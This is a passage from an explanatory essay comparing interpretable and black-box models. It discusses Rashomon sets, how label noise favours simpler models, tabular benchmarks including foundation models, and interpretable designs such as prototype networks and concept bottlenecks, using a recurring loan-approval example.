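There can be many good models even when the ratio of good models to all models is tiny. If each of a tree's 127 places could hold any of 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be about 10¹⁶⁵ trees, and a ratio of one in 10³⁹ would mean about 10¹²⁶ good ones. But having many good seven-level trees does not guarantee that one of them has only six leaves. The ratio also depends on which models the researcher includes in the space. Adding many useless trees lowers it without removing a good one, and strongly correlated features can lower it too.

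Comparing the ratio across tree depths avoids part of this problem. Semenova and colleagues raised the maximum depth from one level to seven. Usually, the training error first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or rose, and then the error stayed about the same while the ratio dropped. On a graph, the two stages form a shape like the Greek letter Γ. All 38 datasets showed all or part of this shape, as did 14 regression datasets with polynomials of increasing degree. The researchers suggest choosing the depth at the corner, beyond which further levels add many more bad trees but hardly improve the best one.

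### Why noise favours simpler models

The 2019 paper links large Rashomon sets to simple models but doesn't explain why large Rashomon sets occur. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that the cause is often label noise, and give an argument in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable.
2. More variable errors make training results a worse guide to new cases.
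3. An analyst who notices this chooses a simpler hypothesis space.
4. The simpler space has a larger Rashomon ratio, so the analyst may find an even simpler model that does as well.

As an example of the first step, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If random noise flips each outcome with probability 0.2, the model is wrong on 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26), and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19.

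The second step follows from a bound on how far a good model's true risk can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

*L*(*f*) − *L̂*(*f*) ≤ (2/(3*n*)) × log(|*R*|/*δ*) + √[ (2*σ*²/*n*) × log(|*R*|/*δ*) ]

Here |*R*| is the number of models in that set and *σ*² is the largest variance of the loss among them. With a million models in the set, 8,000 loans and a *δ* of 5%, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the bound from about 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the bound for real data, because it depends on the true Rashomon set, but it shows the direction of the effect.

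The third step is about what people do, so the researchers simulated it. They added noise to four datasets and chose the depth of a CART tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. As the noise increased, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew for a tree of fixed depth, and the best depth fell. Gradient boosting also did best with fewer trees when there was more noise.

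For the fourth step, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, using decision trees with one to seven levels or linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also proved this for trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that there are enough useless features. Adding a level to a bad tree mostly produces more bad trees, and adding one to a good tree can produce bad trees too, so the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones.

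The third step matters most. Reducing the trees from seven levels to three can raise the ratio by removing bad trees, without adding any good ones. The bank needs the three-level trees to do as well as the deeper ones on held-back loans, and it can check that directly through validation.

The researchers also suggest a shorter route that doesn't depend on what the analyst does. They flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, making 25 random draws at each noise level, and used TreeFARMS to list the good trees after each draw. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise, and in most datasets they also disagreed more with one another. The exceptions were the FICO loan data and one other dataset, which may already have been too noisy for the extra noise to make a difference.

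Their bound on the average disagreement is

2(*L̂* + *θ*)(1 − *L̂* − *θ*) + 2*θ*

where *L̂* is the error of the best model. If that error is 2% and the margin is one point, two distinct good sets of predictions differ on at most 8% of cases on average. If it is 15%, the limit is 29%. So with noisy data, another model that is just as accurate overall might well have approved Maria.

### How much simpler?

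Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, put a number on the effect. If each outcome has a chance *ρ* of being flipped, a model's expected error becomes

(1 − 2*ρ*) × *L*(*f*) + *ρ*

Suppose the bank minimises this error plus *λ* times the number of leaves. The *ρ* at the end is the same for every tree, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dividing everything else by 1 − 2*ρ* shows that the bank is really minimising

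*L*(*f*) + [*λ* / (1 − 2*ρ*)] × (number of leaves)

The noise therefore has the same effect as a higher penalty. If *λ* is 0.01 and *ρ* is 20%, the penalty rises to 0.0167. An extra leaf is then worth adding only if it corrects more than 133 of the 8,000 loans in the cleaner data, compared with 80 before.

If *λ* is zero in the formula, noise of this kind doesn't change which model is best, however complicated that model is. The noise shrinks the differences between models but keeps their order. It makes the best choice simpler only if the bank penalises complexity, either deliberately or because it has too little data to tell the models apart. At *ρ* = 20%, a true difference of two points shrinks to 1.2, and the bank needs about 2.8 times as many loans to detect it. A bank with enough loans could still find and use a complicated pattern in noisy outcomes.

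Noise also narrows the differences between features. Suppose one yes-or-no feature matches the outcome in 80% of cases and another in 65%. With *ρ* = 20%, these figures fall to 68% and 59%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to nine. More features become nearly as good as the best one, which gives the analyst more ways to build a good model.

Boner and colleagues tested the formula on four datasets about reoffending and four about credit. They flipped up to 30% of the outcomes, combined 250 noisy versions of each dataset and used GOSDT's faster successor to find the best tree. The best trees had fewer leaves as noise increased, roughly as the formula predicted, while accuracy on the cleaner test data stayed very stable. They report that, with no noise added, the trees that match a black box on these datasets have four to ten leaves.

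The theorem averages over all possible patterns of noise, and the 250 copies approximate that average. A real bank has only one set of outcomes, so with a small dataset its best tree may differ from the prediction. The formula also assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be flipped, but real noise may be greater for some groups of borrowers than for others. Semenova and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than tight theorems do. Both papers mainly measure loss by counting wrong decisions. With some other losses, a single badly misclassified outlier could determine which models count as good.

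Noise also depends on what the bank records. A default after a sudden job loss looks random if the bank has only the application form, but partly predictable if it also sees monthly salary payments. Boner and colleagues argue that the best methods already predict reoffending almost as accurately as possible, since so much can happen in the two or three years before the outcome is known. They limit that claim to the types of data those methods already use. New kinds of data could reveal a pattern in some of what now looks like noise, and that pattern might be complicated.

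### The conditions

Most of this theory comes from Rudin and her collaborators. In her 2025 paper, she concludes from it that complex neural networks have not made a dent in many noisy problems because they can't. The theorems support a weaker claim, and she states two conditions herself. There must be enough noise to produce a large Rashomon set, and the simpler models must be able to approximate the complex ones well.

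The conditions seem to hold in one of her own projects. Starting in 2007, her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and records of electrical equipment that went back to the 1880s. The data were extremely noisy, and neither boosting nor support vector machines improved on logistic regression. Engineers could also read the logistic regression model and point out problems in the data, which eventually improved the predictions.

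Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported something similar in a 2001 reply to Breiman. All his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data, and his "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Whether it counts as a small model matching a black box also depends on the size limit, because a score with 27 features can be readable without being small.

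The opposite case is an outcome that follows a complicated rule with no noise. Suppose a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its ten switches are on, and every combination is equally common. A decision tree that ignores even one switch is right only half the time. A perfect tree needs 1,024 leaves, and a small tree cannot come close to its accuracy. A person could write the rule in one sentence, and a different kind of small model could capture it, but only if someone thought to use that kind of model.

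The conditions can also pull in different directions. A national lender with fifty million loans has noisy outcomes, which favour a small model, and abundant data, which favour a large one. The bank can test each of them separately:

| A small model is more likely to match if | A black box is more likely to win if | The bank can check by |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are noisy | The features almost determine the outcome | Looking for borrowers with the same records but different outcomes |
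| A few meaningful features carry most of the information | The information is spread over many raw measurements | Comparing a forest that uses ten features with one that uses all of them |
| Data are limited | There are enough data to pin down a complicated pattern | Training both models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 loans and watching whether the gap grows |
| Effects are smooth or simply add up | Many features matter only in combination | Comparing an additive model with a forest on held-back loans |

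## How often do interpretable models match black boxes in practice?

For many predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan, a good interpretable model is about as accurate as boosted trees or slightly less so. It is clearly less accurate when the features almost determine the outcome, and the newest black boxes have widened the gap. The evidence ranges from two famous individual cases to benchmarks with hundreds of datasets.

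### Two well-known ties

Rudin's 2018 paper includes a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

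CORELS, an algorithm that searches for rule lists by branch and bound, found this list in the records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The list was right in about two-thirds of cases, about the same as COMPAS and standard methods such as random forests and boosted trees. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used a logistic regression with only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

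The second case is FICO's competition dataset, which describes about 10,500 people who applied for a credit line secured on their home. The task is to predict who will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin and her collaborators fitted a single small decision tree that predicts correctly for about 72% of applicants, matching the accuracy of boosted trees and neural networks.

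These scores are not far above the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, which would be right about 55% of the time for the Broward defendants (no arrest) and 52% for the FICO applicants (falling behind). The ties suggest that the recorded features hold little information that only the complex methods could use, as the theory predicts for noisy outcomes. Richer records might still add useful information. The FICO data also include the external risk estimate, so much of the work of predicting risk was done before these models were trained.

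Accuracy at a single cut-off can also hide differences between models. A tree with ten leaves gives at most ten different risk estimates, so it cannot rank the applicants within a leaf. This doesn't matter to a bank that only approves or refuses loans, but a bank that sets interest rates according to risk could lose money by using the tree, even if the tree is as accurate as a boosted model.

### Broader comparisons

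Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. Including tuning and cross-validation, they did 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the trade-off, but point out that the comparison left out other kinds of interpretable model. The lack of a strict trade-off also still allows for a small average loss in accuracy, or a large one on a few datasets.

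The benchmark by Billa and colleagues shows that the choice among interpretable methods matters, though it includes no black boxes and so cannot measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) were consistently the strongest. In classification, no method was consistently the strongest, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. A bank that tries only one interpretable model may therefore blame interpretability for poor accuracy that comes from its choice of model.

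The most thorough comparison with black boxes is TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for it and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They ran most methods with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also tested an ensemble, which combines the best settings. The table gives results from the 99-entry leaderboard that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprinted on 31 October 2026, which includes their own model. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are widely used programs for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

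| Method | Classification rating (38 datasets) | Average shortfall | Regression rating (13 datasets) | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4.1% | 2,269 | 1.0% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 19.0% | 1,521 | 10.2% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20.1% | 1,444 | 11.1% |
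| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 25.0% | 1,183 | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a method that leads another by 400 points should win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. The EBM trails LightGBM by 114 points in classification, so it should predict better than LightGBM on about one dataset in three. In regression, it should beat CatBoost on only about one in nine. But the bank's black box is a random forest, and in classification the EBM should beat a tuned random forest on about two datasets in three.

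Elo counts wins but ignores their margins. The shortfall columns compare each method with the best method on each dataset and show how much lower the best method's error is, on average. By this measure the EBM is close to the boosted trees in classification, and both are far behind the leaders.

The EBM in this table is also not quite a model that a person could read. TabArena trains eight copies of most models on overlapping parts of the data and averages their predictions, and the ensembles also average several settings. An average of additive models is still additive in regression, but in classification an average of their probabilities generally isn't, so nobody could draw it exactly as one curve per feature. TabArena also includes no scoring systems or sparse trees, so it shows how much accuracy is lost by using an additive model, which may be less than the loss from using a small one.

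### Why the gap varies so much

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested interpretable and black-box models on seven datasets and found both near-ties and wide gaps. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
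|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (CR) | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| Car evaluation (CA) | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover (CO) | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 |

On the German credit data, where the task is to separate good borrowers from bad ones, logistic regression is only 0.015 behind XGBoost and well ahead of the random forest. The task in the forest data is to identify the main type of tree on a patch of land from features such as elevation, slope and soil. The better of the two readable models is 0.098 behind on this task, and a decision tree that scores 0.844 on such a complicated problem may be too large to read.

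The two datasets differ in size and noise. Two borrowers with the same records may well behave differently, whereas elevation and soil largely determine which trees grow in a place. The tree dataset also has 581,012 rows, enough to learn a complicated pattern. The car dataset helps separate the two explanations. It has only 1,728 rows but no noise, because its creators derived the ratings from a fixed set of rules. Logistic regression performs badly on it, and even the decision tree is 0.042 behind XGBoost.

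The 2025 TabArena results for single datasets suggest the same conclusion. The first four rows give AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The last two give root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Approximate rows | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 770 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.835 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
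| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Airline satisfaction | 130,000 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Noise from aircraft wings | 1,500 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.330 |
| Diamond prices | 54,000 | 612 | 519 | 521 |

The EBM matches the boosted trees on credit-card defaults, even with 30,000 rows, but its error is 45% higher than CatBoost's on wind-tunnel measurements of the sound wings make, with only 1,500 rows. So noise in the outcomes seems to matter more than the number of rows, although a handful of datasets is too few to prove it. The wing data may also contain strong interactions among several features, which an additive model would miss even if the outcomes were noisy.

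The kind of interpretable model also matters. On credit-card defaults, a linear model reached an AUC of only 0.745, so almost all of the loss came from restricting each feature's effect to a straight line, and almost none from modeling each feature with a separate curve. On a small set of blood-donation records, a tuned linear model reached 0.755 and beat all three boosted-tree programs.

An average hides these differences. In 2025, the EBM's average shortfall over all 51 datasets was 14.4%, but it was about 4% on German credit and about 70% on airline satisfaction. The airline shortfall was so large because the best method had an AUC of 0.996, which left an error of 0.004 compared with the EBM's 0.014. The bank would therefore learn more from one test on its own loans than from this average.

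### Have foundation models widened the gap?

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic, so that it can make predictions from new ones. The bank would give it the 8,000 past loans with their outcomes, together with Maria's application, and the network would return her probability of default without further training. TabPFN introduced this approach in 2022 for tables of up to 1,000 rows, and TabICL later extended it to hundreds of thousands of rows.

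These foundation models are black boxes, and they outperform older methods, both interpretable and black-box. Between June 2025 and October 2026, the EBM's average shortfall on TabArena grew from 14.4% to 20.6%. LightGBM's grew even more, from 8.3% to 17.1%. Part of the increase comes from having more entries, since the best of 99 results will usually beat the best of a smaller number. But the foundation models' lead is too large for this to explain the whole increase. In classification, the EBM should beat LimiX-2 on only about one dataset in forty. The top ranks change quickly, and a newer version of LimiX-2 leads a slightly later leaderboard of 109 entries in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

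The lead looks smaller in percentage points. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared the accuracy of many methods, including their own, TICL³, on four collections of classification datasets, some of which overlap. They used at most 1,600 rows for training.

| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
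|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

When every dataset counts equally, the EBM is 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Because training rows were capped, these figures are weak evidence about large datasets, where a flexible model has more to gain.

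Foundation models weaken the argument that limited data favour simple models. A foundation model has already learned the patterns typical of tables, so it can be flexible with less data. Erickson and colleagues found that these models did best on small datasets, even without tuning.

Prior knowledge cannot remove noise, however. On German credit, the version of TabPFN that Erickson and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.787 for the EBM and 0.796 for LightGBM. On wing noise, its error was 1.074, compared with 1.330 for CatBoost and 1.935 for the EBM. In these two cases, the foundation model widened the gap between the EBM and the best black box only where that gap was already large. Newer models might do slightly better on the credit data, but the small differences between very different methods suggest that there isn't much left to find.

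### Readable versions of foundation models

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Their method, KernelICL, computes

prediction for *x* = Σ *wᵢ* × *yᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is 1 if past borrower *i* defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. To get the weights, the network first turns every borrower into a list of 512 numbers, *h*(*x*). In one version, the weight is proportional to

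exp(−*γ* × ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*xᵢ*)‖²)

so borrowers whose lists are closer to Maria's count for more. The number *γ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Another version gives equal weight to the nearest few borrowers and none to the rest. If Maria's five nearest borrowers include four who defaulted, her predicted risk is 80%.

Miftachov and colleagues measured how widely the weights spread by their perplexity:

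perplexity = exp(−Σ *wᵢ* × log *wᵢ*)

Five equal weights have a perplexity of 5. The table shows the results on 55 two-class datasets and what the same average spread would mean for the bank's 8,000 loans.

| Version | Accuracy | Spread, as a share of training rows | Equivalent number of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TabICL, averaged over many runs | 83.33% | no explicit weights | – |
| KernelICL, weights fall with distance | 82.87% | 28.6% | about 2,300 |
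| KernelICL, number of neighbours tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% | about 950 |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% | 5 |

The first version of KernelICL scores only 0.46 points below TabICL, but nobody could check the 2,300 loans needed to understand one refusal. With five neighbours, a loan officer could read every file, but the gap grows to about two points.

Even five neighbours explain only the last step. The loan officer can check the average but cannot see why the network placed these five borrowers closest to Maria, because the 512 numbers have no individual meaning. If Maria paid off some of her debts, the network would move her to a new position among the borrowers, and the officer would have to query it again to find out where. An ordinary nearest-neighbour model doesn't have this problem if it measures distance in late payments and debts. KernelICL therefore gives useful examples,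 but it isn't interpretable in the way a points table is. The bank could also hardly show Maria five other customers' files.

The examples can be sensible. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL chose neighbours with similar glucose levels and body mass index, two established risk factors, while an ordinary nearest-neighbour model treated all features about equally. With five neighbours each, KernelICL correctly classified 75.3% of 154 test patients and the ordinary model 68.8%, a difference of ten people.

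KernelICL did worse when Eisenberg and colleagues reran it with fixed settings on their four collections of datasets, trailing TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points. This result is not directly comparable to the original, because TabICLv2 is newer than the model KernelICL modifies and many of the datasets have more than two classes.

Their own method, TICL³, gives each feature a number instead of giving each past case a weight. It works in three steps:

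1. Fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for all the training cases.
2. For each new case, find the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly, and fit a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them.
3. Add the two models together and use the result to make the prediction.

This resembles LIME, except that the surrogate replaces the black box's prediction instead of explaining it. The coefficients therefore describe the final linear score exactly. TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

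However, each applicant gets a different linear model. On ten of the datasets, the shared model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and the individual corrections raised this to 89.9%. Most of the improvement over a plain linear model therefore comes from corrections that nobody can read in advance, and TabICLv2 determines which past cases shape them. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which neighbours the method selects. A small change in the input can also change the neighbours, and therefore the explanation.

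They also created artificial data in which they knew which features determined each outcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³'s coefficients scored 0.54 at identifying those features, while LIME averaged 0.71 when explaining TabICLv2 from outside. The comparison isn't quite direct because LIME was explaining a different model, but it shows that an exact account of a prediction may not identify the features that matter in the data.

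A foundation model can also produce a readable model that then works without it. Miftachov and colleagues cite GAMformer (2024), which uses a pretrained network to produce the curves of an additive model in one pass. The reader needs only these curves to follow a prediction. The network is still unreadable, but that matters less because anyone can check the curves and test them on new data. This approach still has the limits of additive models, so it probably would not close a gap like the one for wing noise.

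### Are the comparisons fair?

The choice of datasets could favour either side. Advocates of interpretable models made COMPAS and FICO famous, and both datasets are noisy. TabArena's maintainers chose theirs by published rules without this debate in mind, but they left out datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, where simple models might do better. They also excluded tasks that need separate training and test periods, whereas a bank trains on past applicants and predicts future ones. BeyondArena includes such tasks, and the EBM and CatBoost performed equally well on it in a comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, which used at most 1,600 training rows.

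Tuning makes a large difference. In the October 2026 classification results, LightGBM has a rating of 1,185 with default settings, and the EBM has 1,245. Tuning and ensembling raise LightGBM by 231 points and the EBM by only 57, which reverses the order. A researcher who compared the two only with default settings could therefore report that the interpretable model won. CatBoost is an exception because it is ahead of the EBM even with default settings, at 1,377. In 2025 the EBM had a slight advantage because the software didn't stop its training at the one-hour limit that applied to the other methods.

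No benchmark of this kind measures what people do with a readable model after fitting it. For example, the engineers corrected the data for Rudin's manhole model. TabArena gives every method the same fixed columns, so such improvements don't count. Developers of black boxes can also improve their data, but they may find it harder to see what needs fixing.

A one-point difference in accuracy matters only if it isn't due to chance. Suppose the bank's forest beats its points table by one point on the 2,000 held-back loans, and the two disagree on 200 of them. The forest is right on 110 of those and the table on 90. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time. With 20,000 held-back loans and the same proportions, a split that uneven would almost never happen. On German credit, the EBM scores 0.009 below LightGBM, which is less than half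 the typical variation between test splits.

A real difference of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions a year for a lender with a million annual applications. The cost depends on the type of error, since a bad loan usually costs the bank more than a missed good one. One point can matter far more when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never predicts it is right 98% of the time, and a model that finds half of the cases with no false alarms is right 99% of the time.

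## What changes with images, text and large language models?

Each column in the bank's loan data means the same thing in every row, so a points table can use it directly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and what each one represents changes from image to image. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel that showed a bird's wing may show the sky instead, so a rule such as "add 3 points if pixel 20,417 is bright" would be short but useless. A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but its effect still depends on the words around it, as in "not bad". A model for images or text therefore has to learn useful features from the raw input, and neural networks usually do this with millions of weights that people can't interpret.

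The argument from label noise is weaker here too, because a clear photograph of a bird usually leaves little doubt about the species.

### Was an understandable sentiment model infeasible?

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that it seemed infeasible to build a sentiment model that was both accurate and understandable, and they expected the same problem with images and audio.

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) came fairly close to such a model in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. Their Aug-GAM is an additive model with a weight for each short phrase, so "not bad" can have a different weight from "bad". The difficulty is the number of phrases. SST2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, contains almost 109,000 different three-word phrases. In a smaller set of financial news, 91% of three-word phrases appear only once, too rarely to learn a weight for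 each from the data alone.

Aug-GAM gets around this with BERT, a language model that turns each phrase into a list of numbers *φ*. Training then finds a single list of weights *w* for the whole model, and the contribution of a phrase is

*w* · *φ*(phrase)

Similar phrases have similar lists of numbers, so the model can estimate the weight of a rare phrase from more common ones. After training, the developer can store one number for each phrase and discard BERT. The table compares the accuracy of Aug-GAM, a linear model on phrase counts, and a version of BERT trained further on each task.

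| Task | Phrase counts (TF-IDF) | Aug-GAM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news, sentiment | 84.9% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Tweets, emotion | 89.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Aug-GAM is four to six points behind BERT. On SST2 that means about 70% more errors, but an additive model can still be useful despite the large vocabulary. Negation is still a problem when the words involved are far apart, because no three-word phrase covers both "not" and "bad" in "not, in my opinion, bad". A reader can check the few phrases in one sentence, but not the whole dictionary of 100,000 weights.

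BERT's advantage comes mostly from difficult sentences. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, average accuracy fell by only about half a point.

Rule-based models have also improved. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) uses a language model to help train a classifier made of logical rules. The classifier comes within 1.65 points of BERT at sorting news by topic. So the 2016 claim was too strong for models with many readable parts, but it still looks right for models with only a few rules about single words.

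### Networks that compare an image with examples

For images, some researchers keep the neural network but make its last steps readable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a network called ProtoPNet, which classifies an image in four steps:

1. Turn each part of the image into a list of numbers.
2. Compare these lists with stored prototypes, which represent parts of training images.
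3. Give each prototype a similarity score.
4. Add up the scores, with weights, as evidence for each class.

In Rudin's example, the network recognises a clay-colored sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training images. The developers only have to label each image with its species, not mark the parts of the bird.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined are on par with some of the best networks of the time. Combining them also gives the reader several times as many comparisons to check.

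An earlier prototype network, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), correctly classified 99.22% of handwritten digits in a standard test. Two versions without the prototype layer scored 99.24% and 99.23%. The test is too easy to show much about the accuracy lost by making a network interpretable, since a network from 1998 had already reached 99.2%.

The comparisons can also mislead. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two image parts can have similar lists of numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. KernelICL had the same problem with its five "nearest" borrowers. A reader who sees two patches with a high similarity score assumes a reason for the match, such as the colour of the throat, but the network may have matched them on something else.

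### Concept bottlenecks and their leaks

A concept bottleneck model gives its intermediate features names. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, the model has two parts:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

A neural network estimates concepts such as "red wings" or "short beak" from an image of a bird. A simpler model, often linear, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the network labels a shadow as a black wing, a person can correct that concept and see how the prediction changes.

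According to *Reading Is Believing* (2024), an early concept bottleneck model was about as accurate as standard black boxes at diagnosing X-rays and identifying birds. Labelling the concepts by hand takes a lot of work, however, and *Language in a Bottle* (2022) had GPT-3 write them instead. The resulting models beat a linear probe, a linear classifier on a network's unnamed features, by 1.5% on average across eleven image datasets. Their advantage was clearest with few training images. A linear probe is a modest baseline, though, so this doesn't show that concept-based models can match a network trained in full for each task.

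Concept bottlenecks also leak, meaning that the concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose two species both have red wings. If the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for the other, the second part of the model can tell them apart by that difference. A reader would see that both birds have red wings and would have no idea why the predictions differ. In the terms of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), this is task leakage:

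*I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)

The predicted concept *Ĉᵢ* has more mutual information (*I*) with the label *Y* than the true concept *Cᵢ* does. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept can also leak information about other concepts. Some models add a bypass that lets the final step use the image directly.

Checking whether the concepts are accurate doesn't detect this kind of leak, because 0.91 and 0.93 both count as correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the second classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information.

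*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that models whose "concepts" are random words still score far above chance, which is a sign of how serious leaks can be. A concept model's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it uses the concepts as people understand them.

Low leakage isn't enough either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not have helped it predict the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the final step. The second part of the model then could not distinguish the two red-winged species unless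 another concept separated them. Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes.

The same problem may explain some of the best results on text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of 208 concepts to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and classified the SST2 reviews with 90.1% accuracy. A correction step raised this to 94.1%, compared with 94.6% for the unrestricted RoBERTa. Across four datasets, the corrected model was never more than about half a percentage point less accurate than the unrestricted one, and on two it was slightly more accurate.

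ChatGPT wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction uses the training labels to set a concept's target score to zero whenever the text belongs to another class. For example, the review "The acting is superb, but the film is a bore" is negative. If "strong acting" is on the positive list, the network is trained to give this review a score of zero for strong acting. The score then starts to measure "strong acting in a review that is positive overall", which is close to the label itself.

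The test accuracy is still valid, because the network isn't given the answers for new reviews. The names of the concepts are less certain. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate whether the texts that activated a concept most strongly fitted its name, and their model did better than earlier ones. But those texts are the clearest cases, so the ratings wouldn't show whether the names also fit mixed reviews.

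### Features written by a language model

Another approach uses a language model to produce named features and leaves the decision to a small model. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as follows:

1. The language model writes ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a text contains financial terms.
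2. It reads every training text and answers the ten questions.
3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each answer.
4. The language model receives the errors and the effect of removing each feature, then replaces the features that don't help.
5. The new set replaces the old one only if it does better in cross-validation. The search makes fifteen such attempts.

They tested the method on news topics, emotions in online comments, and FICO's home-loan data rewritten as text.

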